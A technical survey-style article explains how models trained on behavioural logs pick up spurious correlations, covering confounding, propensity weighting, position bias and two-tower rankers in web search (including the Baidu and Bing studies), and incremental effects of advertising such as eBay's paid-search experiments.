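# Spurious correlations and shortcuts in models trained on behavioural logs

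## What behavioural logs record and how they mislead a model

A behavioural log records situations, what a system or person did in them, and what people did next. A search engine stores each query, the results it returned and the links that users clicked. A shop stores the products it recommended and the ones that sold. A car with cameras stores the driver's steering along with images of the road ahead. These records cost little to collect, and companies use them to train models that rank search results, place adverts, recommend videos and steer vehicles, and to tune chat assistants.

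Training a model on behavioural logs means adjusting its internal numbers until its output for each of many past records is close to what actually followed. The outcome is the response that the model learns to predict or increase, such as a click, a purchase or a thumbs-up. Training does not distinguish features that cause the outcome from features that merely occur alongside it, so the model can use either kind if doing so reduces the error.

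Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, contrast logs with ordinary training sets, such as labelled photographs, where every example comes with the right answer. A log of news recommendations holds a description of the reader, the list of articles the system chose, and how many of them the reader opened. It holds no response to the lists the system could have chosen instead. The rule that made the choices is called the logging policy, and it may be a program, an editor or a doctor. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) uses the same notation for giving a patient a medication and aiming an advert at a user. Swaminathan and Joachims call such data biased and incomplete because it mostly records the choices the policy favoured, with few or no examples of the alternatives.

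A careful engineer also stores the propensity, the probability that the logging policy showed a given item in a given place or took a given action. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes it in every data point, along with the context, the action and the reward. The textbook also lists logging mistakes that engineers make in practice, such as recording the wrong propensities, including the propensity among the model's inputs by accident, or storing the action that a business rule substituted for the one the policy chose. A model with the propensity among its inputs can copy the old policy's judgement of an item instead of learning about the item itself.

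### An advert with no effect

Suppose a shop has 2,000 users, half of them keen and half casual. Its logging policy targets the keen ones: 800 of the 1,000 keen users see an advert, and 200 of the 1,000 casual users do. Keen users buy at a rate of 10% and casual users at 1%, whether or not they see it. The advert does nothing at all. The log looks like this:

| | Saw the advert | Did not see it |
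|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 80 of 800 bought (10%) | 20 of 200 bought (10%) |
| Casual users | 2 of 200 bought (1%) | 8 of 800 bought (1%) |
| All users | 82 of 1,000 bought (8.2%) | 28 of 1,000 bought (2.8%) |

In the bottom row, people who saw the advert bought almost three times as often as those who didn't, entirely because the columns contain different mixes of people.

Keenness is a confounder here, a variable that influences both what the system showed and the outcome. Seeing the advert is a spurious feature, an input that is correlated with the outcome in the log but does not cause it, so the correlation can vanish when conditions change. A model that relies on a spurious feature instead of the features its designers intended has learned a shortcut.

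Researchers don't always use these terms so consistently. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation between an input and the target spurious if the input is irrelevant to the intended solution. Its running example is a model that uses the background of a photograph to classify a bird as a land bird or a water bird. Water in the background is spurious if the model is meant to judge the bird by its body, but relevant if it is meant to judge by habitat, so someone has to state the purpose before anyone can apply the label. Many machine-learning papers also use "confounder" for the shortcut feature. In the shop example, this would mean calling the advert the confounder, although the actual confounder is keenness.

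An intervention sets a feature or an action deliberately, whereas observation records it as it occurred. Statisticians write "do" to mark an intervention. The observed purchase rate among users who saw the advert, P(purchase | advert), is 8.2%. If the shop showed the advert to all 2,000 users, there would be 100 keen buyers and 10 casual ones, so the rate under intervention, P(purchase | do(advert)), is 5.5%. Showing it to nobody would also give 5.5%. A manager who used the 8.2% to forecast sales from a campaign aimed at all 2,000 users would expect 164, but the campaign would bring in 110, the number already in the log.

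In general the comparison is between P(outcome | action, features) and P(outcome | do(action), features). The two agree when the features include every confounder: among keen users both are 10%, among casual users both are 1%. Leave keenness out and they come apart. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, who work at the advertising company Criteo, write down the correction. With x₁ for the features that the model uses and x₂ for the one it leaves out,

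P(click | do(action), x₁) = Σ P(click | action, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | x₁),

where the sum runs over the values of x₂. The weights matter most. The formula averages over x₂ as it occurs among all users with features x₁, whereas the raw log averages over x₂ as it occurs among the users who received the action. In the shop, that is the difference between an even split of keen and casual users and a split of four to one.

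Recorded propensities give the same answer. If each purchase is weighted by one divided by the buyer's probability of seeing the advert, the 80 keen purchases (probability 0.8) count as 100 and the 2 casual purchases (probability 0.2) count as 10, which again makes 110 in 2,000. A random traffic slice needs no such correction, because chance decides what the system shows for a small share of users or requests. The mix of keen and casual users is then the same among those who saw the advert and those who didn't, so the log shows a purchase rate of 5.5% in both groups, apart from sampling noise.

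### Four origins of spurious features

Customers' keenness affected the sales figures through the logging policy, which in this case was the shop's targeting. Logs also pick up spurious features in three other ways: users choose what they respond to, the recording process distorts the outcome, and people who already suspect the outcome leave traces of their suspicion. The distinction matters in practice because randomising a slice of traffic breaks the link with targeting, but users still decide whether to respond.

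A logging policy can introduce a confounder even when the company has recorded every input to it. Merkov and colleagues give an example. On day 0 a recommender picks items at random, and the team trains a click model on x₁ alone. Leaving out x₂ is safe because it had no influence on what users saw. On day 1 the new model chooses the items, with a little randomness, and clicks rise. The team then trains a model on both x₁ and x₂ and deploys it on day 2, and clicks rise again. But the engineers decide that x₂ is not worth the trouble and go back to training on x₁ alone, now using the log from day 2. In that log, x₂ influenced both what users saw and whether they clicked, so it is now a confounder. On day 3 the model picks the wrong items for some users and the click rate falls.

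In the simulation, the model recovers on day 4 because the day 3 log again comes from a policy that ignores x₂. But if the team is running an A/B test, which splits users at random between two versions, and trains both versions on the shared log, the version without x₂ keeps performing badly for as long as the test lasts. Giving each version its own log fixes this but leaves each with less training data. All of these clicks are simulated, so the experiments show that ordinary engineering practice can cause the damage but not how often it does, despite the word "pervasive" in the paper's title. A more familiar case is the order of results on a search page, where users click more on whatever is at the top.

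A study of LaunchCast, Yahoo's online radio service, shows how users select what they rate. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports on 5,400 listeners who took part in 2006. Of these, 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. About 94% said they very often rate songs they love, 78% songs they hate, and 36.5% songs they feel neutral about. The researchers also had every participant rate ten songs drawn at random. Four and five stars were many times rarer among these ratings than among those the same people had volunteered. In the roughly 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings agreed well, so the listeners had not become harsher.

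Part of the gap exists because listeners could steer the station towards music they liked. The rest depends on who chooses to rate. If only fans rate live recordings, "live" will correlate with high ratings in the log, even though other listeners don't like a song more for being live. Testing a model on more volunteered ratings will not expose this error.

The way a system records the outcome can also create a spurious correlation. *On Evaluating Session-Based Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (Diaz, 2021) gives the example of streaming services that automatically play the top recommendation after a short wait, so the log contains plays that nobody chose. If comedies happen to occupy that slot, comedy will correlate with plays even though nobody chose them for being comedies. Thumbnails cause a similar distortion, since a striking picture draws people to an item they would otherwise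 pass over, and the click partly reflects the picture's appeal. Diaz's position paper gives no estimate of the size of these effects, which he expects to vary a good deal between domains such as radio and shopping.

Behavioural logs also contain traces of people who know, or suspect, how things will turn out. The horse Clever Hans, after whom some researchers name the problem, seemed to understand spoken questions, but he was reading the questioners' faces and failed when he could not see a face. Medical records contain similar cues. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters et al., 2012) retells a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 cases and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% to 87%) and large ones (73% to 69%). Doctors knew the size of the stones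 and gave the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small ones, who made up 270 of its 350 cases but only 87 of the 350 operations. The choice of treatment therefore reflects what the doctor already expected. Weighting the two sizes as they occur among all 700 patients gives estimated success rates of about 83% for surgery and 78% for the other procedure, provided that stone size is the only confounder.

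That condition is harder to meet in a hospital than in a shop. A recommender's inputs are all recorded, as Merkov and colleagues stress, so a company can in principle adjust for them, but a doctor's bedside impression may not appear anywhere in the data.

### How users' beliefs create a spurious link

Sometimes the link comes from the user's own reasoning about what she cannot see. Feder, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, take a shopper who is looking at a vintage coat online. She sees the material and a stylised photograph. She does not see the year of manufacture, and she knows that she does not. So she fills the gap with a belief about how likely the coat is to be genuine, and that belief depends on the retailer. They write her perceived value as

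ṽ(x, r | e) = Σ v(x, x̄, r) · p(x̄ | x, r, e),

where x stands for the described properties, r for what the platform adds, such as a photograph or a match score, x̄ for the hidden fact and e for the environment, here the retailer. The sum runs over the possible values of x̄.

For example, a shopper values a genuine vintage coat at $100 and a copy at nothing, and the price is $50. At a shop where she gives the coat an 80% chance of being genuine, it is worth $80 to her and she buys it. At a shop where she gives it a 30% chance, it is worth $30 to her and she leaves. The coat's actual age affects neither decision. If the shop she trusts uses sepia photographs and the other doesn't, sepia will correlate with sales in the log, and a model trained on both shops' records can use it to predict sales. The model will then overestimate sales at a shop with sepia photographs and a worse reputation.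 Giving the model the true year of manufacture, which the platform may know, doesn't help, because the model can then use the year to explain purchases that the year didn't influence.

People also differ in how they explain what a platform shows them. Feder and colleagues call users "believers" if they think a film's recommendation score follows from its qualities, and "skeptics" if they suspect that the platform chooses which qualities to display to suit its recommendation. A believer and a skeptic can leave identical records but need different models when conditions change. On synthetic data, an ordinary model was right about skeptics 78% of the time in familiar conditions but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, in a new environment. A model trained only on skeptics, with a penalty for relying on the environment, was right 71% and 76% of the time respectively. The other experiments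 use real beer reviews and clothing photographs but construct the users' choices, so they show what would follow if people reasoned in this way but are not evidence that people do.

### Why a model relies on one feature and not another

Most logs contain causal features as well as spurious ones, so a model could ignore the spurious ones. Whether it does depends partly on predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the outcome in the training data. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) add a second factor, availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input. They built artificial data with two features. The core feature matched the correct label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was less reliable, but they scaled up its signal to make it easier to extract. When the signal was 64 times as strong and the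 shortcut matched the label 85% of the time, networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and this over-reliance was greater in deeper networks. If the shortcut was available enough, a network could rely on it more than on the core feature.

The same pattern appeared with images. A standard image network relied too heavily on the larger of two coloured shapes, even when the smaller one was the better predictor. In photographs of birds, removing patches of the background made the network more accurate on birds outside their usual surroundings.

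Hermann and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, differences in availability do not bias a linear network, one whose output is a plain weighted sum of its inputs. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find that linear networks favour shortcuts all the same when most training examples carry them. Suppose the examples fall into groups whose centres lie in unrelated directions. The size of the weight that the trained network puts on group k's direction is then

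πₖmₖ / (s + πₖmₖ²),

where πₖ is the group's share of the examples, mₖ the distance of its centre from zero, and s the average spread within groups. Set m and s to 1. A group with 90% of the examples gets a weight of about 0.47 and a group with 10% gets about 0.09, a fifth as much. Set s to zero and both weights equal 1, however lopsided the groups. The two results are compatible, since Hermann and colleagues varied the strength of the signal and assumed a small spread, while Lim and colleagues varied the number of examples that carry the signal and kept the spread.

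Both teams worked with images and artificial data, so applying their findings to behavioural logs is an inference, though it looks like a fair one. A model receives an item's place on the page or its past click count as a single clean number, while the subject of an article is spread across all its words. A logging policy that targets one kind of user also naturally produces unbalanced groups.

### Predicting an outcome and choosing an action

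A shortcut is a fault in how a model arrives at its prediction, whereas a wrong target is a fault in the outcome it is trained to predict. With a wrong target, the model predicts the outcome for the right causal reasons, but the outcome is not what the designers wanted. For example, a service may learn from the lowbrow film people pick tonight, although they would have picked a highbrow one if choosing days ahead. The two faults can be hard to tell apart, and it is disputed whether a chat assistant's flattery is a shortcut or the result of a wrong target.

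The harm a shortcut does depends on how the prediction is used. An accountant who forecasts the shop's sales for next month, with the same targeting in place, is right to use 8.2% and 2.8%, because those are the correct rates for the groups that the targeting produces. The marketing department, which decides who sees the advert, needs the rates under intervention. The accountant's figures would lead it to pay for adverts that sell nothing.

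Bottou and colleagues met this problem in the advertising system of Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They considered whether the model that estimates clicks on a page's second advert should take account of the estimated appeal of the advert above it. In a sample of 4,000 pages, users clicked the second advert 7.5% of the time when the top advert was strong (high estimated appeal) and 6.2% when it was weak. Splitting the pages by the second advert's own estimated appeal reversed the comparison. Users clicked weak second adverts 4.8% of the time under a strong top advert and 5.1% under a weak one, and they clicked strong second adverts 15.6% and 18.1% of the time respectively. The likely confounder is the user's intention, since people who search with a purchase in mind click more on every advert. The reversal is better treated as an illustration than as a finding, because one of these groups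 has only 32 clicks and differences of this size could easily be chance.

If it is real, though, the new input would probably make the click model more accurate and lose the company money. The model would give lower estimates to second adverts on commercial pages, so more of them would miss the minimum score for the main column and end up in the sidebar, where fewer people notice them.

A model that chooses actions also shapes the data used to train its successor, which creates a feedback loop. For example, the adverts a model selects today determine which clicks the company can record tomorrow, and the next model trains on those clicks. Chat assistants are open to the same problem. A user-signal model, which predicts a logged reaction such as a thumbs-up, can rely on a shortcut without much harm while it only forecasts. But if a company uses it as a reward model, its scores select another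 model's outputs or train that model, and those outputs then contain more of whatever the shortcut favours.

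## Web search: position on the page mistaken for relevance

Search engine users click results near the top of the page more than those further down, even when the results are equally good. They start reading at the top and often stop before the bottom, and many trust the engine to have put the best results first. Researchers call this position bias, and it can affect any ordered list. Uber describes it in the home feed of its food-delivery app, where customers are less likely to order from the same store when it appears lower down. They may never look at the store, even if it is on the screen.

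A common description of this behaviour, the position-based model, multiplies two probabilities:

P(click) = P(user examines the position) × P(user finds the document relevant).

Suppose users examine the first result in 90% of searches and the second in 45%, and find each page relevant in 60% of the cases where they examine it. They then click the first page in 54% of searches and the second in 27%. A ranker (a model that orders results) that learns from these clicks without correction, which researchers call naive, will score the first page well above the second and keep them in the same order.

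A naive ranker can copy its predecessor's ordering even when position is not one of its inputs. Suppose the old engine favoured long-established websites. Those sites filled the top places and collected the extra clicks that top places get, so a site's age predicts clicks in the log. The new model learns to favour old sites too, and its own log will show the same pattern. The spurious feature is anything the old ranker used to sort the page that users don't care about.

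### Separating position from relevance

Engineers can correct for position bias if they know how often users examine each position. Inverse propensity scoring divides each click by the probability that the user examined its position, just as it divided each purchase in the shop example by the probability that the system showed the advert. A click in first place counts as 1/0.9 and a click in second place as 1/0.45, so 54 and 27 clicks per hundred searches both come to 60. A few clicks in rarely examined positions would get very large weights, so engineers usually set a minimum for the probability. With a minimum of 0.1, no click counts as more than ten.

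The log records clicks but not glances, so the examination probabilities have to come from somewhere else. Engineers can shuffle results for some users, or look for documents that different versions of the ranker happened to put in different places. A two-tower model instead estimates the effect of position and the relevance of documents together, from the same clicks:

P(click) = σ(θₖ + γ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

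Here θₖ is a position term for place k, and γ is a relevance term for a particular document and query. The sigmoid function σ turns their sum into a probability, so a sum of 0 becomes 50%, −1 becomes 27% and +1 becomes 73%. In a large system, a neural network, or tower, produces each term. The relevance tower takes features of the query and document, and the bias tower takes the position and perhaps the device type. Engineers train both towers together. When the model is in use, documents have no position yet, so engineers drop the position term and rank by relevance alone.

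*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) lists YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex among the companies whose engineers have trained such models. The paper examines when the split between position and relevance can be trusted.

In a small example with one query, the engine always puts document 1 first, where users click it 50% of the time, and document 2 second, where they click it 27% of the time. If the position term for first place is set to 0, document 1's relevance term is also 0. For document 2, the log determines only the sum of its relevance term and the position term for second place, which is −1.

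| Explanation | Position term, second place | Relevance term, document 2 | Predicted clicks in second place | Predicted clicks if document 2 moves to first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally relevant | −1 | 0 | 27% | 50% |
| Document 2 is worse | 0 | −1 | 27% | 27% |
| Document 2 is better | −2 | +1 | 27% | 73% |

All three explanations fit the log perfectly, but one produces a tie, one puts document 1 on top, and one puts document 2 on top. Infinitely many others fit too, because one can add any number to the position term and subtract it from the relevance term. A billion more searches with the results in the same order would measure the 27% more precisely but would not show how to divide it between position and relevance. A naive ranker in effect uses the middle row, where position has no influence.

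Moving document 2 to first place shows which of the three explanations is correct. The position term there is 0, so the click rate depends only on relevance. The expected rate is 50% under the first explanation, 27% under the second and 73% under the third.

A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters predict the same data. Hager and colleagues give two ways for a two-tower model to be identifiable, apart from a constant that shifts every document equally and so doesn't affect the ranking. One is for documents to move between positions. Two positions are linked if the same document has appeared in both for the same query. If these links connect all the positions, directly or through other positions, the clicks determine the position terms. This requirement comes from earlier work by Mouxiang Chen and colleagues on a wider family of click models.

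A document doesn't have to appear in every position. If one document moves between first and second place and another between second and third, the two comparisons together link first place to third. But if an engine shuffles results 1 to 5 and results 6 to 10 separately, and never moves a document between the two groups, the model can't separate the effect of position from the effect of content when the lower half gets fewer clicks. Swapping only neighbouring results in a random slice of traffic would be enough to link all the positions, given enough searches.

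The other way uses similar documents instead of identical ones and needs no swaps. Real rankers compute relevance from features, such as how well a page's words match the query, so two nearly identical documents should receive nearly the same relevance term. If one appears first and the other second, the pair can substitute for a swap. The model is then approximately identifiable if such pairs connect all the positions and the relevance model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the features don't cause sudden jumps in the score.

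The proof includes a bound on how far rival explanations can drift apart. Let Δₖ be the difference between two explanations in their term for position k. If documents with features x₁ and x₂ appear in positions 1 and 2, then

|Δ₁ − Δ₂| ≤ 2L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where L is the most that the relevance score can change per unit of distance between feature lists. With L = 1 and two documents 0.05 apart, rival explanations can differ by at most 0.1. The position terms in the table differ by at least 1 from row to row, so such a pair would leave at most one of the three explanations standing.

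These conditions conflict in practice. Every extra feature makes it less likely that two documents are similar in all of them, and a deep network can give similar documents very different scores. Extra inputs to the bias tower add to the difficulty, because five positions, three types of content and two types of device make 30 combinations to connect instead of five positions. Hager and colleagues therefore suggest using fewer features and simpler networks when no randomised data is available, but acknowledge that too simple a model will get users' behaviour wrong.

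### When the old ranker makes the errors worse

The logging policy, here the old ranker, determines which documents appear in which positions, and therefore whether the new model is identifiable. Hager and colleagues ask whether the policy can still harm a model that is identifiable. Their answer depends on whether the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true click probability for every document in every position.

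Let ε be the model's error on a given document, query and position, defined as the true click probability minus the predicted one. Let π be the probability that the old ranker put that document in that position for that query. The position terms stop changing during training when, for each position, the average of π · ε over queries and documents is zero. The relevance terms stop changing under the same condition, except that the average is taken over positions.

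A well-specified model can make every ε zero. The averages are then zero whatever the values of π, so a strong old ranker and a weak one lead to the same estimates, which is the paper's first lemma. If the model is misspecified, some errors remain, and π determines how much weight each one gets when they cancel out. By the second lemma, errors correlated with placement can then bias the estimates, even in an identifiable model.

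Suppose each query has one helpful page and one poor page, with relevance terms of +1 and −1. The old ranker could tell them apart, perhaps because it used complaints from users. The new model has no such input and must give both pages the same relevance term. The true position term for second place is −1. With unlimited data, the new model would arrive at these estimates:

| Old ranker's ordering | Clicks in first place | Clicks in second place | Estimated position term, second place |
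|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 31% | −0.80 |
| Helpful page first 90% of the time | 68% | 16% | −2.45 |
| Helpful page always first | 73% | 12% | −3.00 |
| Poor page first 90% of the time | 32% | 46% | +0.62 |

Even with a random ordering, the estimate is slightly wrong, because averaging over two unlike pages changes the sigmoid's shape. The error is much larger with the good ranker, because the model attributes the poor quality of the pages that usually appear second to the position itself. With the bad ranker, second place looks like an advantage.

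A wrong position term then distorts relevance. Suppose an average page, with a true relevance term of 0, always appears second and gets clicked 27% of the time. A model with a position term of −2.45 has to give this page a relevance term of +1.45 to match its click rate. The page would outrank an equally good one that had appeared first, so correcting for position can also overshoot.

Hager and colleagues propose weighting each record by 1/π. This corrects for which documents appear in each position, whereas ordinary inverse propensity scoring corrects for how often users examine the position. In the example with 90% good orderings, a helpful page in first place gets a weight of 1/0.9 and a poor page there gets 1/0.1. The reweighted log has an even mix of helpful and poor pages in both positions, and the estimate returns to −0.80. It does not return to −1, because the new model still can't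 distinguish the pages. If the helpful page always came first, the log would have no records of the reverse order to weight up, and the estimate would stay at −3.

### The simulation on Bing's data

To test the theory, Hager and colleagues needed to know the true position terms, which no real log contains, so they simulated clicks. They used MSLR30K, a dataset from Microsoft's Bing search engine with 31,531 queries, 136 features for each query-document pair, and expert relevance grades from 0 to 4. They kept at most 25 documents per query. They set the true position term at position k to −ln k, which is 0 in first place, −0.69 in second and −2.30 in tenth. For a document's relevance, they used either the expert grade or an artificial score computed from the features with a linear formula or a small neural network.

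The researchers trained a strong ranker on the experts' grades to act as the logging policy. It showed results in random order for a set share of the searches, called the temperature. At a temperature of 0, every user with the same query saw the same ranking, and at 1, every ranking was random. Each training log contained a million simulated searches, and the researchers ran everything three times.

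When the model matched the simulated users, the results followed the theory. Models that computed relevance from features recovered the true position terms even at a temperature of 0, with no swaps. A model that learned a separate relevance term for each query-document pair failed at 0 but succeeded at every higher temperature tested. Once a model was identifiable, changing the temperature made no difference.

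They then broke the match in three ways. They fitted a linear relevance model to users whose preferences were not linear. They gave the old ranker all 136 features and the new model only the first 100, as might happen if a company applied business rules without recording them. Finally, they replaced the trained ranker with one that sorted documents by the experts' grades. The features can't fully predict those grades, so this in effect gave the old ranker a powerful input that the new model lacked.

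In all three cases the estimated position terms were wrong, and the error grew as the ranking became less random. It was just as large when the old ranker was designed to put the least relevant documents on top. So the uneven placement of documents causes the error, whether or not the old ranking was good. Estimates from completely random rankings were close to the true values but still slightly off.

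Weighting by display probability removed the old ranker's contribution whenever its rankings had some randomness. At a temperature of 0, they had none, and the weighting changed nothing. The estimates at all the higher temperatures converged on the same values, though these were still somewhat wrong because the model was also inaccurate. The probabilities came from counting how often each document appeared in each position. This is easy with a million simulated searches over a fixed set of queries, but much harder with real queries, many of which occur only once.

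The effect on users is less certain than the effect on the estimates. In these simulations, at least with a dataset of this size, wrong position terms did not always go with a worse ranking. Hager and colleagues take this as a reason not to judge a click model by its ranking score alone, but it also means a company could estimate position terms badly and see little harm.

### Is the old ranker to blame?

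The paper responds to *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022), by Zhang, Yan and colleagues at Google Research and the University of Illinois. That study reported that two-tower models get worse as the ranker that produced the log gets better. If so, each improvement to a company's search engine would make its logs worse for training the next model.

They attribute this to confounding. A document's true relevance affects both where the old ranker puts it and whether users click it, so position becomes a clue to relevance. Position is also easier to learn from than the many query and document features, so the bias tower may account for clicks that were due to good content. In the extreme case, a perfect old ranker's positions could explain the clicks so well that the relevance tower, the only one engineers deploy, learns nothing. Luo, Zou and colleagues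 also treat relevance as a confounder in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank Needs Unconfounded Propensity Estimation*.

Zhang and colleagues support this with a proof and with experiments. The proof assumes a log in which some wrong setting of the parameters fits the clicks as well as the true one. They show that a continuous family of settings then fits equally well, and that only the true setting gives the best ranking. They only postulate that training ends up at a wrong setting, reasoning that the bias tower learns faster. In the experiments, they mix varying amounts of the true relevance into the old ranker, and the relevance tower gets worse as the amount rises.

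Hager and colleagues reproduced the decline but reject the explanation. A two-tower model takes in both the position and the features that indicate relevance, so it already adjusts for the confounder if those features capture everything that influenced both the placement and the clicks. Hager and colleagues trace the decline to the design of the experiments, which sorted documents by expert grades and always showed them in the same order. When they replaced the grades with a ranker trained on the features, the effect of the old ranker shrank greatly. On their conference poster, they call the earlier results "mostly a simulation artifact".

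The two sides are closer than this suggests. Zhang and colleagues' proof starts from a wrong setting that fits as well as the true one, which is the definition of an unidentifiable model. The omitted feature that Hager and colleagues blame is a confounder, like the input that engineers dropped in the Criteo example. The two sides still disagree about whether an old ranker that works well is harmful in itself or only when it used information that its successor lacks. Hager and colleagues have the better argument on this point, since their well-specified models recovered the right answer when the old ranker was the strongest they could train.

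What engineers should do depends on which explanation is right. Zhang and colleagues try to stop the bias tower from learning about relevance. Their simpler method, dropout, randomly switches off the tower's output during training so that the model can't depend on it. The other, gradient reversal, adds a side task in which the bias tower's internal values must predict relevance, then reverses the training signal so that the tower unlearns whatever helps with that task. Both methods risk also removing some of the real effect of position from the bias tower, which would push that effect back into the relevance tower. Hager and colleagues would rather record everything the old ranker used, introduce some randomness, and check whether the model's click errors correlate with placement. Zhang and colleagues consider randomisation impractical because it harms users and ranking systems need a great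 deal of data. That objection is stronger against randomising the whole log than against a few swaps between neighbouring results.

### Evidence from real searches

Hager and colleagues simulated every click in their study, but Zhang and colleagues also tested gradient reversal on live traffic. Over four weeks on a popular web store, users clicked significantly more with this method than with an ordinary two-tower model. This is good evidence that the method helped that store, but it doesn't show why. The store's old ranker may well have used information that the new model lacked, and if so, both explanations predict a problem for the ordinary model.

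The largest public test uses data from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Baidu's researchers released a log of 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, along with experts' grades for nearly 400,000 query-document pairs. In their comparison, four methods of correcting for bias did no better overall than a naive ranker. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) because they had found several problems with it. For example, the original test of propensity scoring had used position-bias figures built into a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's clicks, and meaningless placeholder entries made up about a fifth of the data.

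They trained their rankers on about 1.8 million sessions. Four methods of estimating position bias gave similar results, all showing a strong advantage for the top positions, so there was a bias to correct. The next table shows results for rankers that used the same language-model features and for two baselines that used no clicks. The ranking score adds up the experts' grades of the top ten results, giving more weight to higher positions. The click error measures how poorly a model predicts clicks.

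| Method | Ranking score (higher is better) | Click error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 | – |
| Naive | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| Two-tower | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| LambdaRank, no correction for position | 8.23 | – |
| BM25 | 9.54 | – |

The two-tower model predicted clicks better than the naive one, but its gain in ranking was not statistically significant. Propensity scoring made the ranking worse. Switching to LambdaRank, a training method that compares the results on a page with each other, helped far more than any correction for position. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by the words they share with the query, beat every ranker trained on clicks, including those that used the BM25 score as an input.

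A correction can therefore explain clicks better, as intended, without producing a ranking that experts prefer. The researchers consider several reasons. Users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. The training data contains only top-ten results, whereas the experts also graded documents from much further down. Only 12.7% of the experts' queries occur in the training data. The old ranker may also have been strong enough to limit what a new model could learn from its log.

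They think the model was probably identifiable, because the four estimates of position bias agreed. But they also note that documents on Baidu probably changed position because of information missing from the log, not by chance. Estimates that all rely on the same non-random movements could agree and still be wrong.

De Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, tested the confounding explanation on the same data. They first trained a model to reproduce Baidu's ordering from the documents' features. It did so closely, which is direct evidence that the features contain enough information for a new ranker to copy the old one. They then scored rankers against the experts' grades, with 1 being a perfect ordering. Random order scored 0.317 and the reconstructed Baidu ranker 0.353, so Baidu's placement did correlate with relevance,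 as the confounding explanation requires.

The remedies for confounding did not help. The ordinary two-tower model scored 0.375, slightly above the naive ranker's 0.366. It scored 0.369 with dropout and 0.366 with a correction proposed by Luo and colleagues. Both remedies brought the model back roughly to the naive level, as one would expect if they had mostly removed the genuine effect of position. The two-tower model also did no worse on queries that the old ranker already handled well.

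de Haan and Hager conclude that they found no evidence of confounding. The test is a mild one, however. A ranker trained directly on the experts' grades scored 0.539, so the reconstructed Baidu ranker covered only about a sixth of the distance from random order to that level. Zhang and colleagues predict serious harm when the old ranker is very good, and by this measure Baidu's wasn't. The reconstruction may also understate the real ranker, since it learned from one set of queries and the experts graded another. And the study left out gradient reversal, the method that had worked in the web store.

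The ranker that scored 0.539 did much better on the experts' scale than the rankers trained on clicks, despite having far less training data. Experts judge a document against a query, while users may be partway through a longer search and want something the query doesn't express. If the two groups disagree about what is relevant, even a perfect correction for position bias would not close the whole gap.

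## Advertising and product recommendation: purchases that would have happened anyway

Search logs make the results that the old ranker put on top look better than they are. Advertising logs similarly make an advert look more effective than it is, because the people who see it are largely those a model picked out as likely buyers. Many of them would have bought the product anyway, but an ordinary sales report counts their purchases as caused by the advert.

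Suppose a shop has two kinds of customer. Regulars have a 60% chance of buying running shoes this month, and an advert raises it to 62%. Newcomers have a 5% chance, and the advert raises it to 15%. A model trained on people who saw the advert will predict 62% for regulars and 15% for newcomers, so a system that targets likely buyers shows the advert to regulars. For every hundred regulars who see it, the shop records 62 sales, but the advert caused only 2 of them. Showing it to a hundred newcomers would have led to 15 sales, 10 of them caused by the advert.

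The quantity the shop needs is the incremental effect, the difference that the advert makes for a customer with features x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x].

Y(1) is 1 if the customer buys after seeing the advert and 0 otherwise. Y(0) is the corresponding outcome if the customer has not seen it, and E is the average. The advert's effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is 0.02 for regulars and 0.10 for newcomers. No log contains both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person on the same occasion.

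The model in this example predicts purchases correctly, and regulars really do buy because they like running shoes, so it has not learned a shortcut. Its target is wrong, because the shop wants sales that would not have happened without the advert. The spurious correlation appears when someone uses the same log to estimate the advert's effect. A feedback loop can then make the problem worse. If the shop moves its budget to wherever adverts seem to sell most, nearly every regular sees one, leaving few who haven't for comparison.

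### eBay's search adverts

Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report field experiments on adverts that eBay paid to show beside search results. Some of these adverts appeared when a search included the company's name. Someone who searches for "ebay shoes" already intends to visit eBay, and the free results link to the site anyway. eBay stopped buying these brand-name adverts on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines but kept them on Google. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free links, and the researchers found no measurable short-term benefit from the adverts.

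Adverts for searches without the brand name, such as "guitar", were more likely to reach people who weren't thinking of eBay. eBay switched these adverts off in about 30% of American regions and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. A simple regression of sales on advertising spending had given an estimated return of more than 4,000%, or about 1,600% after controlling for region and date. The experiment gave an estimate of −63%, a loss of 63 cents for every dollar spent. The 95% confidence interval ran from −124% to −3%, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the whole interval is far below the regression estimates.

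The regression failed because eBay paid by the click. When more people wanted to buy something, more of them searched and clicked on adverts, so advertising spending and sales both went up. Controls for region and date remove only the part of this correlation that comes from differences between regions or dates.

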